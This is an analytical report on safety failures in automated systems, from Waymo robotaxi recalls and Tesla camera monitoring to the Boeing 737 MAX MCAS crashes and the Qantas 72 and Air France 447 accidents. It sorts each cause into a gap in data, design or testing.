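Tesla began work on an improved monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November to NHTSA. It later estimated that the update, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. Even for those three the claim is weak, since an earlier warning does not guarantee that the driver avoids the crash. Tesla apparently claims no benefit for the other six. Its estimate is easier to believe than Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, which was also a manufacturer's test of its own product, because Uber's result was flattering and Tesla's is not.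 In a second 2026 file with the same title, which opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA raised the concern that the monitor fails both before and after the update.

NHTSA calls the conditions in these crashes "common", so they don't belong to the long tail. Tesla had built a monitor for degraded cameras, so this isn't a design gap like the one at Tempe. The monitor may have learned from too few examples of glare and dust, which would be a data gap. Or Tesla may have set its threshold high to avoid false alarms, or not tested it in enough bad weather before release. Nothing in the file shows which of these explanations is right.

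Glare can also completely hide a vehicle from the cameras. In April 2025 Tesla said it had a "direct photon-counting" method that eliminated the effect of glare. Almost a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed it or which cars had it.

Nine crashes is probably an undercount, because Tesla told NHTSA that "internal data and labeling limitations" had prevented it from uniformly identifying all the relevant crashes. These limitations were in Tesla's crash records, not its training data. NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. It is unconfirmed whether the October 2026 Tesla crash in Fairfield belongs with them.

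### Five Waymo recalls in a year

NHTSA had investigated Waymo before the school-bus cases. According to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, the agency opened a probe in May 2024 after 22 reports of possible traffic violations or other unexpected behaviour, including 17 collisions, and ended it after Waymo updated its software.

Waymo filed five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. The figures for the first three come from its filings, and those for the last two come mostly from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

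| Recall | Vehicles | What the robotaxi may do | Events Waymo tied to it | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drive on past a stopped school bus | 12 citations | None |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slow, but not stop, for floodwater on faster roads | 1 | None; the car was empty |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Enter freeway construction zones at speed | 13 | None |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving | 11 | None |
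| November 2026 | 4,488 | Move off against a police officer's signal to stop | 1 collision | None |

The lack of injuries fits Waymo's claim that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But these recalls concern situations that endanger children and road workers, and a single collision could be very serious.

### Stopped school buses

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed video of a Waymo robotaxi driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. By early December the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 similar cases. Atlanta's public schools knew of six. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) describes an Austin case in which the robotaxi passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the robotaxi was still in the road.

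Waymo explained the fault in its filing of 10 December. The robotaxis had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then set off again too early. They had a feature that kept them from holding up *priority vehicles*, which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting robotaxi was in the bus's way and moved the robotaxi on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

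Moving out of a bus's way is normally good behaviour, and Waymo wrote that the feature had existed before August without causing this problem. The engineers had plainly provided for stopped school buses, but they seem to have missed how the new predictions would affect the old feature. Running the August release through enough simulated school-bus stops should have exposed the problem, so the filing suggests a test gap, although Waymo did not disclose what it had tested. There was also a small design gap, because nothing gave staying stopped priority over clearing the way until the update changed the ranking.

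School buses stop on ordinary streets every school day, and every US state requires traffic to stop for them. That makes it hard to agree with Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana, who called the Atlanta incident an "edge case", as Baron reports.

Waymo finished updating the fleet on 17 November. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) that performance around school buses was now "better than human drivers". Waymo's safety board had reviewed how often human drivers pass buses illegally, but the company left those rates out of its filing. Outsiders can't check the claim because they would need both those rates and the number of stopped buses the robotaxis had encountered.

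CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the Austin district as saying that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, after the supposed fix. In its recall, Waymo had tied only 12 citations to the fault, so if both counts are right, the other eight had another cause. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when students board and leave buses, and said that the company refused.

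### A wrong answer from Michigan

One possible source of the remaining violations is *remote assistance*, in which a person far away gives a driverless car information or advice, while the software still does the driving. The software can send that person a question when it can't resolve a situation by itself.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one such exchange. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a four-lane Austin street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

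The robotaxi's software sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the robotaxi waited for an answer, a fourth car drove past. The assistant answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

Six vehicles passed the bus illegally that morning. Five were ordinary passenger vehicles, presumably with human drivers, and four of those passed while the robotaxi waited for an answer. Until the answer came, the robotaxi had behaved better than those four drivers. This doesn't excuse its violation, but it makes Waymo's comparison with human drivers more plausible than the citations alone would suggest.

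The software stopped correctly and asked the assistant the right question. If it had waited for the stop arms to fold in, there would have been no violation. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its account does not establish what the assistant could see or how long they had to answer. A data gap might explain why the software had to ask about a bus with flashing lights, but the illegal pass came from a human error that the system accepted without a further check, even though its cameras had a view of the bus.

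NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* (2026). The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo completed the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That period includes the school summer holidays, but also the spring and the first months of the new school year.

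The violations continued for months after Waymo's update to remedy them, so either they had at least one cause besides the August release that Waymo blamed, or the update did not fully work. NHTSA now wants to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

A separate NHTSA investigation concerns a Waymo robotaxi that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how the nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue and hurried into the road between it and the large SUV ahead. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but still hit her, causing minor injuries. A child running out from between cars is one of the best-known hazards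 in driving, and nothing published so far indicates that Waymo had left it out of its training, design or testing. The robotaxi may have had too little time to avoid her, or it may have been going too fast for a street full of parents and children.

### Dark traffic lights

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights across a large part of the city, and some Waymo robotaxis stopped in the streets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists the episode among the company's software struggles. Waymo explained that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, the normal rule for human drivers, but sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm. With so many signals dark at once, the requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

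By that account, Waymo's engineers had a rule for dark traffic lights, and it worked at many junctions. They had not prepared for hundreds of dark lights on the same evening, which is a design gap in the fallback. The gap probably went unnoticed because a test with one dark light and one available assistant would have gone well.

Remote assistance works best when cars need help at different times. A blackout, a flood or a large street party affects many cars at once, and the reliability of remote assistance then depends on how many staff there are as well as how good their answers are.

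### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the event in San Antonio, Texas. According to the recall filing, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and drove in.

Waymo described the defect as slowing but not stopping "on higher speed roadways". The sensors had already found the hazard, so the fault was in the car's response. The engineers may have been reluctant to stop a car in fast traffic, where another vehicle could hit it from behind. That would resemble Cruise's rule of pulling over after a collision, which was also usually sensible but dangerous in one case. Waymo did not explain its reasoning, but a design gap fits the filing better than a data gap does.

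Waymo had no permanent fix when it filed the recall on 6 May. It restricted operation in places and weather where flooding was more likely, and changed its maps. NHTSA (2026) replied that Waymo must amend its report to describe the final remedy. CBS News reports that Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because robotaxis were entering flooded streets, so the April restrictions may not have been enough.

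### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering rides on freeways in November 2025. According to Baron, its engineering director Pierre Kreitmann noted at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. The company therefore knew about the general hazard before the incidents that followed.

The recall filing lists one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, all in Phoenix. Robotaxis drove past ramp closure signs and entered construction zones planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On 18 May, seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into a closed lane. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that his car sped up among construction signs and lights, with police in the distance, and that he told his fiancée they were going to die in the car.

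Seven cars made the same mistake on one day because they ran the same software. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver may well read it correctly, but every car in a fleet has the same gap in its software. After the first car's error, the others get no warning unless someone at the company notices in time.

Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or may not have recognised the construction zone. The first explanation suggests a design gap, since the software would have recognised the zone but ranked another hazard above it. If the software missed the zone, a shortage of training examples is a reasonable guess at the cause. Waymo added that both explanations could apply at once, and did not state how many of the 13 events belong to each.

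The remedy improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also enabled more remote assistance for cars that had entered a zone. It began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

### Closed lanes and California's ban

Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, Waymo robotaxis were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. On 5 November, three drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a robotaxi on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars during a *traffic break*. In a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example while somebody clears debris (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*).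 The robotaxi briefly used the shoulder before the police blocked that too.

Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, but three more robotaxis entered closed lanes on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from all state freeways on 11 November. A department spokesman called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban covers both driverless testing and paid rides, and will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

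Waymo replied that the incidents on US 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It suspended freeway rides in its other markets too and filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November. At the end of November, its only remedy was still to stay off freeways.

By then Waymo had made changes after the April incidents, after those in May and again on 6 November, and after each change its cars had entered closed lanes again. The variety of closures may partly explain this. The April cases involved ramp signs and the May cases cones. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, drawing on the recall filing, reports that in October and early November the robotaxis failed to correctly identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Each update may have handled the closures already seen and missed the next kind, as would happen with a long tail of different situations.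 Variety can't be the whole explanation, though, because cones were involved in both the May cases and the later ones.

Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* cites an interview with The Verge in which Phil Koopman blames Waymo's move to end-to-end learning for its trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones. A model that learns from examples can mishandle a familiar object in an unusual context. If he is right, the problem is a gap in the training data. The seven cars that drove between cones in May fit his account. But Waymo also blamed priorities, and it says its system is not purely end-to-end. Nobody outside the company can say which part failed.

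Clubic adds that remote assistance is less useful on a freeway, because an answer takes time. A car at 100 km/h travels about 280 metres during a ten-second exchange, and may already be among the workers when the answer arrives. A robotaxi on a city street can usually stop and wait, as the one in Austin did, but stopping in a live freeway lane is dangerous.

### Police hand signals

The other recall of 19 November stems from a crash that TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* dates to 8 May 2026. A robotaxi came to a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. It recognised an officer's signal to stop and halted at the line. Cross traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the traffic cleared, the robotaxi moved off without a signal to go and collided with a car that had been hidden from view.

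Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Waymo's report on what is probably the same crash, in Austin. An officer had directed the other driver into the junction. The robotaxi was moving at 8 mph, nobody reported an injury, and both cars needed towing. Tiền Phong reports that this is the only collision Waymo has linked to the fault.

Of the five recalls, this one gives the clearest evidence of a design gap. Waymo found that the software did not adequately retain the police officer's order while the officer was out of sight. The robotaxi had detected the officer's signal and responded to it correctly, so a shortage of examples of police officers does not explain the crash. Uber's software similarly lost information it already had at Tempe, where it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

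In a statement to Engadget, Waymo called the two November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), Waymo started sending out the hand-signal update in mid-September, about four months after the crash. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the last cars received the update on 6 November, the day of the traffic break on Interstate 280.

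## Aircraft accident investigations

None of the systems in these Boeing 737 MAX and Airbus A330 accidents used machine learning, so the accidents can reveal gaps in design and testing but not in a model's training data. The nearest equivalent to a training data gap is in the flight simulators where pilots practise. Engineers fit a simulator to measurements from test flights, and those flights left out full stalls.

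All four accidents began with false measurements of the air flowing past the aircraft. In three of them, the false measurement was of the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing *stalls*, losing much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Software that receives a falsely high angle may lower the nose of an aircraft that is flying normally.

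### How MCAS moved the tail

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found during development that the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. It changed the aircraft's aerodynamics to reduce this tendency and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version worked:

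1. MCAS became active if a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted and the reading from one angle-of-attack sensor exceeded a threshold, which varied with speed.
2. It turned the stabilizer to push the nose down. In the two crashes, the first of these movements lasted nine or ten seconds.
3. When the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS returned the stabilizer to its original position.
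4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with switches on their control wheels. If they did this and the reading was still high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS, even if the other sensor's reading was different. If the sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS would not return the stabilizer to its earlier position by itself. Each time the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS would move the stabilizer again five seconds later. The FAA (2022), the US regulator that had approved the aircraft, listed the use of a single sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the stabilizer as safety issues.

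### What the crews faced

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20° higher than its right. The captain's *stick shaker*, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, switched on as the nose lifted for take-off. The captain's instruments showed a lower airspeed and altitude than the first officer's, and the crew asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed on radar.

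When the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They corrected this, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS from operating for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS moved the stabilizer more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully correct the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

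Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Soon after lift-off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5°, 59.2° higher than the reading from the right. The captain's stick shaker switched on, the left and right airspeed and altitude readings differed, and a general warning called Master Caution appeared.

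MCAS pushed the nose down twice. The pilots discussed the *cutout switches*, which disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabilizer, and judging by the flight data, they used them. But the stabilizer was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder captured two brief electric corrections to the stabilizer, which would have been impossible with the motor disconnected. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again and the aircraft began its final dive.

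### What Boeing's simulator tests left out

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. In an engineering simulator, Boeing moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would, and asked pilots to respond. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the control column getting heavier and notice the nose dropping.

Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing how pilots responded to the stabilizer movement "regardless of underlying cause", so it did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading. The pilots in these tests faced no stick shaker and no alerts that airspeed or altitude readings disagreed. The stabilizer system safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed also left out these effects. On the accident flights, the false reading that activated MCAS also triggered these warnings.

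In line with FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and act immediately to relieve the force on the control column. If the movement continued, it assumed they would identify a runaway stabilizer and follow a memorised procedure: hold the column firmly, disconnect the automatic systems, set the cutout switches and adjust the stabilizer manually.

On this basis, Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determines how reliable the equipment has to be and what procedures and training pilots need. In March 2016, Boeing decided to revise MCAS for flight at lower speeds. It repeated the assessment with pilots in a simulator and left the classification unchanged.

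The evidence for a test gap is strong because Boeing itself described what it had simulated. The gap was easy to miss because Boeing's engineers had identified the dangerous event and tested it, but without the distractions that would accompany it in service. Uber's engineers, by contrast, had made no provision for jaywalkers.

### Would a fuller test have saved the aircraft?

On the flight immediately before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same 20° difference between sensors. After several automatic stabilizer movements, the captain used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again. The crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

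That crew showed that pilots could survive the fault, but neither they nor the two crews who died reacted immediately, as Boeing had assumed pilots would. If Boeing had tested pilots with all the alerts present, it would quite likely have seen similarly slow and varied responses, and would have had reason to classify the hazard as more severe.

The NTSB is more cautious, concluding that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts but not claiming that a better test would have prevented the crashes. It based its account on preliminary accident reports. MCAS activated along with the other alerts on all three flights, so there is no comparison group. The pilots in Boeing's simulator presumably knew they were taking part in a test, which may have helped them as much as the absence of a stick shaker.

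Poor maintenance is a competing explanation for the Lion Air crash. After landing, the captain of the earlier flight told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts. The next flight had the same sensor error, so any maintenance in between had not fixed it. Repairing the fault would have prevented the crash that day. But sensors do fail in service, and one airline's maintenance can't explain both crashes, because the Ethiopian aircraft belonged to another airline and had a much larger sensor error.

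The pilots may also have known too little about the system. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered that the flight manual include a description of the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and an instruction to set the cutout switches and leave them there. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches and may have benefited from the new instructions, but the aircraft still crashed, perhaps because it was already badly out of trim.

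The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes further failings, including fragmented oversight of MCAS and Boeing's rejection of an MCAS indicator light, which might have helped the pilots pick out the most urgent problem. The NTSB found that both crews lacked tools to identify the most effective response. Confusing displays therefore help to explain why the crews struggled. This explanation is compatible with a test gap, which helps to explain why Boeing did not find out beforehand that crews would struggle.

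MCAS's reliance on a single sensor is the strongest candidate for the decisive flaw. Air101 (2019) quotes an FAA official who said that, under the planned repair, MCAS would compare both sensors and stay off if they differed by 5.5° or more. It would also activate only once, unless the problem had been completely resolved. The sensors differed by about 20° on the Lion Air flight and 59° on the Ethiopian flight, so the revised software would not have activated on either. A fuller simulator test could have revealed the danger, but removing it would still have required this design change or something like it.

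### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on a flight from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The drop threw almost everyone who was not strapped in up to the ceiling. The nose dropped again, less violently, under three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed safely.

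ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigators, traces the dives to one of three units that supply the flight computers with speed, altitude and angle of attack. Two minutes before the first dive, this unit began mixing brief wrong values, or *spikes*, into its output. The computers' filter for bad angle-of-attack readings worked on almost all of the spikes.

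Airbus usually had the computers take the median of the three units' values, so that a single extreme value would have no effect. This was less safe for the angle of attack because of where the sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft was moving slightly sideways through the air, the two sensors on the right could give similar wrong angles, and the median would then be one of those angles instead of the correct one from the left.

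The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and relied on the following safeguards to keep out bad values:

- They compared all three readings 25 times a second. If one of them differed too much from the median for more than a second, they ignored air data from that unit for the rest of the flight.
- As soon as sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, they stopped using the current readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
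- In normal operation, they limited how fast the value could change, so a sudden jump had little effect.

When the 1.2 seconds were up, the computers used the current average of sensors 1 and 2 once without comparing it with sensor 3 or limiting the change, so a wrong reading at that moment could get through. Airbus wanted a new reading then because it considered 1.2 seconds the longest an aircraft could safely rely on an old one while manoeuvring.

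The simulation that matched the first dive used two spikes from sensor 1:

| Time | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | About 2.3° | About 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First spike begins (0 seconds) | Far too high | About 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| First spike ends, within a second | About 2.3° | About 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| Hold ends during a second spike (1.2 seconds) | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° |
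| Second spike ends (about 1.6 seconds) | About 2.3° | About 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

The 26° is the average of 50.6° and 2.3°. The limit on the rate of change, which normally protected the aircraft, made things worse here by slowing the return to the correct value.

Two functions responded to the false angle. Stall protection moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, by 4°, and a function that compensates for a tendency to pitch up at high speed added another 6°. Both stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's sidestick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

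Airbus also tested other causes. Its simulations showed that the recorded elevator movement was enough to explain the dive without turbulence, and that the pilots' inputs could not have caused that movement. The second dive required a more complicated pattern of at least four spikes and two holds. The manufacturer ran these simulations itself, but the fault messages from the flight are independent evidence that fits the same explanation.

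### Why nobody at Airbus had thought of it

Airbus introduced the flaw while fixing another problem. The original filter came from the A320 and had no hold. On a test flight of an A340 in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 temporarily gave wrong readings, and the computers rejected the correct reading from sensor 1. Airbus then redesigned the filter and added the 1.2-second hold. Waymo's school-bus problem started in a similar way, when a change to its prediction software disrupted a feature that had been working.

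The safety assessment of the new filter included the possibility of a dive that the crew could not counteract, but it identified only one cause, two units supplying wrong angles at the same time. Airbus calculated the probability of this as less than one in a billion per flight hour and believed that the filter could cope with any failure of a single unit.

Information from outside did not correct this belief. The units' manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes as a possible failure. Airbus knew about spikes but had seen very few on any one flight. Its tests of the new filter covered the problem from 1991 and checked that the redesign had not broken anything else. The ATSB considers it unrealistic to expect those tests to have included two spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless someone had already suspected a problem.

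This was a design gap that the tests missed. The ATSB thinks the engineers could probably have found it by examining how the filter responded to every type of input, especially when it switched from one mode to another. They could have asked what would happen if a reading was wrong just as the hold ended, without having to predict the fault in the unit. When Airbus reviewed its filters for other measurements after the accident, it found several more weaknesses in handling multiple spikes, though none were serious.

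This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s, a rate of about 3.6 per 100 million hours. The certification guidance allowed up to 10 per 100 million hours for an outcome of this severity, so the aircraft met its safety target despite the flaw. Pedestrians away from crosswalks and trucks crossing highways are far more common. A company would learn little about a situation as rare as this one by operating more aircraft for a few more years.

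The main alternative explanation is the faulty unit, because the aircraft would not have dived without the spikes. Investigators never established what triggered them. They considered a software bug, a hardware fault and electromagnetic interference unlikely, and had too little evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip.

However, the same unit had malfunctioned in the same way in September 2006. The crew got false stall warnings over 30 minutes but reported no effect on the flight path. The fault was therefore not enough to cause a dive without the unlucky timing and the gap in the filter.

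The ATSB judged the pilots' response timely and appropriate and found no link between the fault and the airline's maintenance, so neither is a good alternative explanation. Seat belts made a large difference to the harm. Among the people whose situation the investigators could establish, 31% of those wearing a belt were injured, compared with 93% of those sitting without one.

Airbus has since redesigned the filter so that wrong data from any one unit cannot affect it, according to ATSB (2011). Of these accidents, Flight 72 provides the clearest evidence that a coverage gap was the cause, because the investigators had the exact rule that failed, a simulation that reproduced the dive, and an earlier flight on which the same fault did no harm.

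### Air France Flight 447

Eight months later, another A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet at night. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's accident investigation agency, BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders, which search teams recovered from the Atlantic in 2011. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit.

At 2:10:05 a.m., ice crystals probably blocked the *pitot probes*, forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight computers switched to *alternate law*, a mode with fewer protections. The anti-stall function that had contributed to the Qantas dive does not operate in this mode.

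The copilot in the right seat took control and pulled the nose up to 11° within about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed and lost speed. His colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. The left display showed the correct speed again after 29 seconds.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning started to sound continuously. The pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall. When the captain returned at 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and its angle of attack soon exceeded 40°. None of the three pilots diagnosed the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board.

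The stall warning may have misled the pilots. It stopped after 54 seconds, when the speed readings became invalid, although the aircraft was still deep in the stall. Later the pilot flying pushed the nose down, which was the correct action. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back on. A pilot who didn't know why this happened could easily conclude that lowering the nose had caused the problem.

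### What the pilots had practised

All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season. The BEA lists no other exercise of this kind for the two copilots, and notes that their original A320 courses had not included one. The captain had also done one in 1997, in a session that covered flight at 35,000 feet. His earlier training on the A300 had included a stall from level flight at 33,000 feet. The copilot in the left seat had trained in alternate law, including the shaking that a wing produces near a stall.

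*Flawed Training* (Donoghue, 2011) describes weaknesses in stall training across the industry. Pilots traditionally practised on the approach to a stall, before the wing had stalled. They applied full power, kept the wings level and lowered the nose as little as possible, to limit the loss of height. They spent much of their effort on setting up the manoeuvre correctly. Donoghue quotes an airline training supervisor who compares the exercise to synchronized swimming, which "has nothing to do with swimming safely across a river".

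The pilot's response on Flight 447 resembled this exercise. When the warning sounded, he applied full thrust and kept the nose up. At cruising altitude, engines have little extra thrust available, so adding power can't quickly restore speed. Increasing thrust can also push the nose up if the engines are mounted under the wing. Airbus and Boeing have since changed their advice to prioritize lowering the nose, and Donoghue writes that reducing thrust may sometimes be better in a high-altitude stall. Nobody can know whether the pilot was following his training or simply reacting, but his training would not have taught him to respond differently.

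### Where the simulator data ran out

Airlines can't safely stall a real airliner at high altitude for practice, so pilots depend on simulators. A simulator uses tables and equations that engineers derive from flight tests to calculate how the aircraft will move. AIN's *Understanding High-altitude Aerodynamics Is Critical* explains that these data cover only the test flights supplied for the simulator's approval, and that the simulator's behaviour outside the conditions of those flights is "guesswork at best". The simulator would still move convincingly, which might teach a pilot the wrong lesson.

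Better simulators would need stall measurements that hardly anyone had. AIN's *Simulators Still Not Accurate Enough On Stalls* cites Boeing engineer Paul Bolds-Moorhead on how hard it is to develop such data for high altitudes, where manufacturers typically don't test how transport aircraft behave in a stall. Low-altitude data are a poor substitute because at high altitude an aircraft flies at a larger fraction of the speed of sound, and its wing stalls at a lower angle of attack.

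The gap resembles a data gap in machine learning, except that the engineers knew where their data ended, while a developer of a learned driving system may not know which scenes are missing.

Engineers can fill part of the gap without stalling an airliner. According to *Behind the Scenes* (Rosenkrans, 2014), Bihrle Applied Research used wind-tunnel tests to build an adjustable stall model for aircraft with swept low wings, a low tail and engines under the wings. An expert pilot can ask for changes to the model while flying the simulator. Wind tunnels are better than flight tests for measuring some effects, such as whether the aircraft resists rolling or rolls further as it stalls, but they also have limits.

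### The FAA's experiment with stall models

The FAA wanted to know whether such models were good enough for training. Rosenkrans reports that Jeff Schroeder, the agency's chief scientific and technical adviser on simulators, described a 2013 experiment to a training conference. The experiment compared four stall models, including the unmodified model that came with the simulator.

Ten test pilots first judged how realistic the models were. Nine had stalled a real 737, one of them more than 500 times. In another part of the experiment, 40 airline pilots trained on the different models until they could reliably recover from several stalls. (The article describes them as 747 pilots, which is odd if the simulator represented a 737.) All 40 then took a test on a model that Boeing had developed for the specific aircraft type.

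This is a sensible way to measure whether a cheaper, less specific model teaches the right skill. If pilots who trained on it did as well on Boeing's model as those who had trained on Boeing's model, airlines could use it with some confidence. Schroeder gave no scores, saying only that recent experience suggested full-stall training was feasible in simulators and that the recovery could expose deficiencies in a small number of pilots.

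The final check also took place in a simulator, so the experiment could show that a skill carried over from one model to another. The result's relevance to a real aircraft depends on how accurate Boeing's model is. The main evidence of its accuracy is the test pilots' opinions, and they had probably not stalled real aircraft at the cruising altitudes where Flight 447 stalled, since there had been so little testing there.

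Schroeder also warned that stall training can do harm. A pilot might feel the stick shaker activate in turbulence, assume the aircraft has stalled and push the nose down hard. In the worst case his group saw, a pilot then over-corrected repeatedly, and the load on the aircraft swung between 0.2 and 2.2 times normal gravity. The pilot might afterwards think the recovery had gone well.

US rules now require full-stall training. When Schroeder spoke in 2013, all airlines operating under the main US airline regulations had until 2018 to comply. He estimated that compliance would require models of about 50 aircraft variants in roughly 300 simulators. His group's proposed specification included some randomness, because no aircraft stalls the same way twice and pilots could otherwise memorise the simulator's behaviour.

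### Would better practice have saved Flight 447?

The missing simulator data matter most for the last three minutes of the flight, when the aircraft was in a full stall that no training simulator of the time could reliably reproduce. In the first 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the pilots had to recognise an airspeed failure, hold a steady attitude and avoid climbing. A simulator could have represented all of that, so the gap in training for this part of the accident was in the choice of exercises. Schroeder said that airlines could do most of the new training, particularly on preventing stalls, with the equipment they already had.

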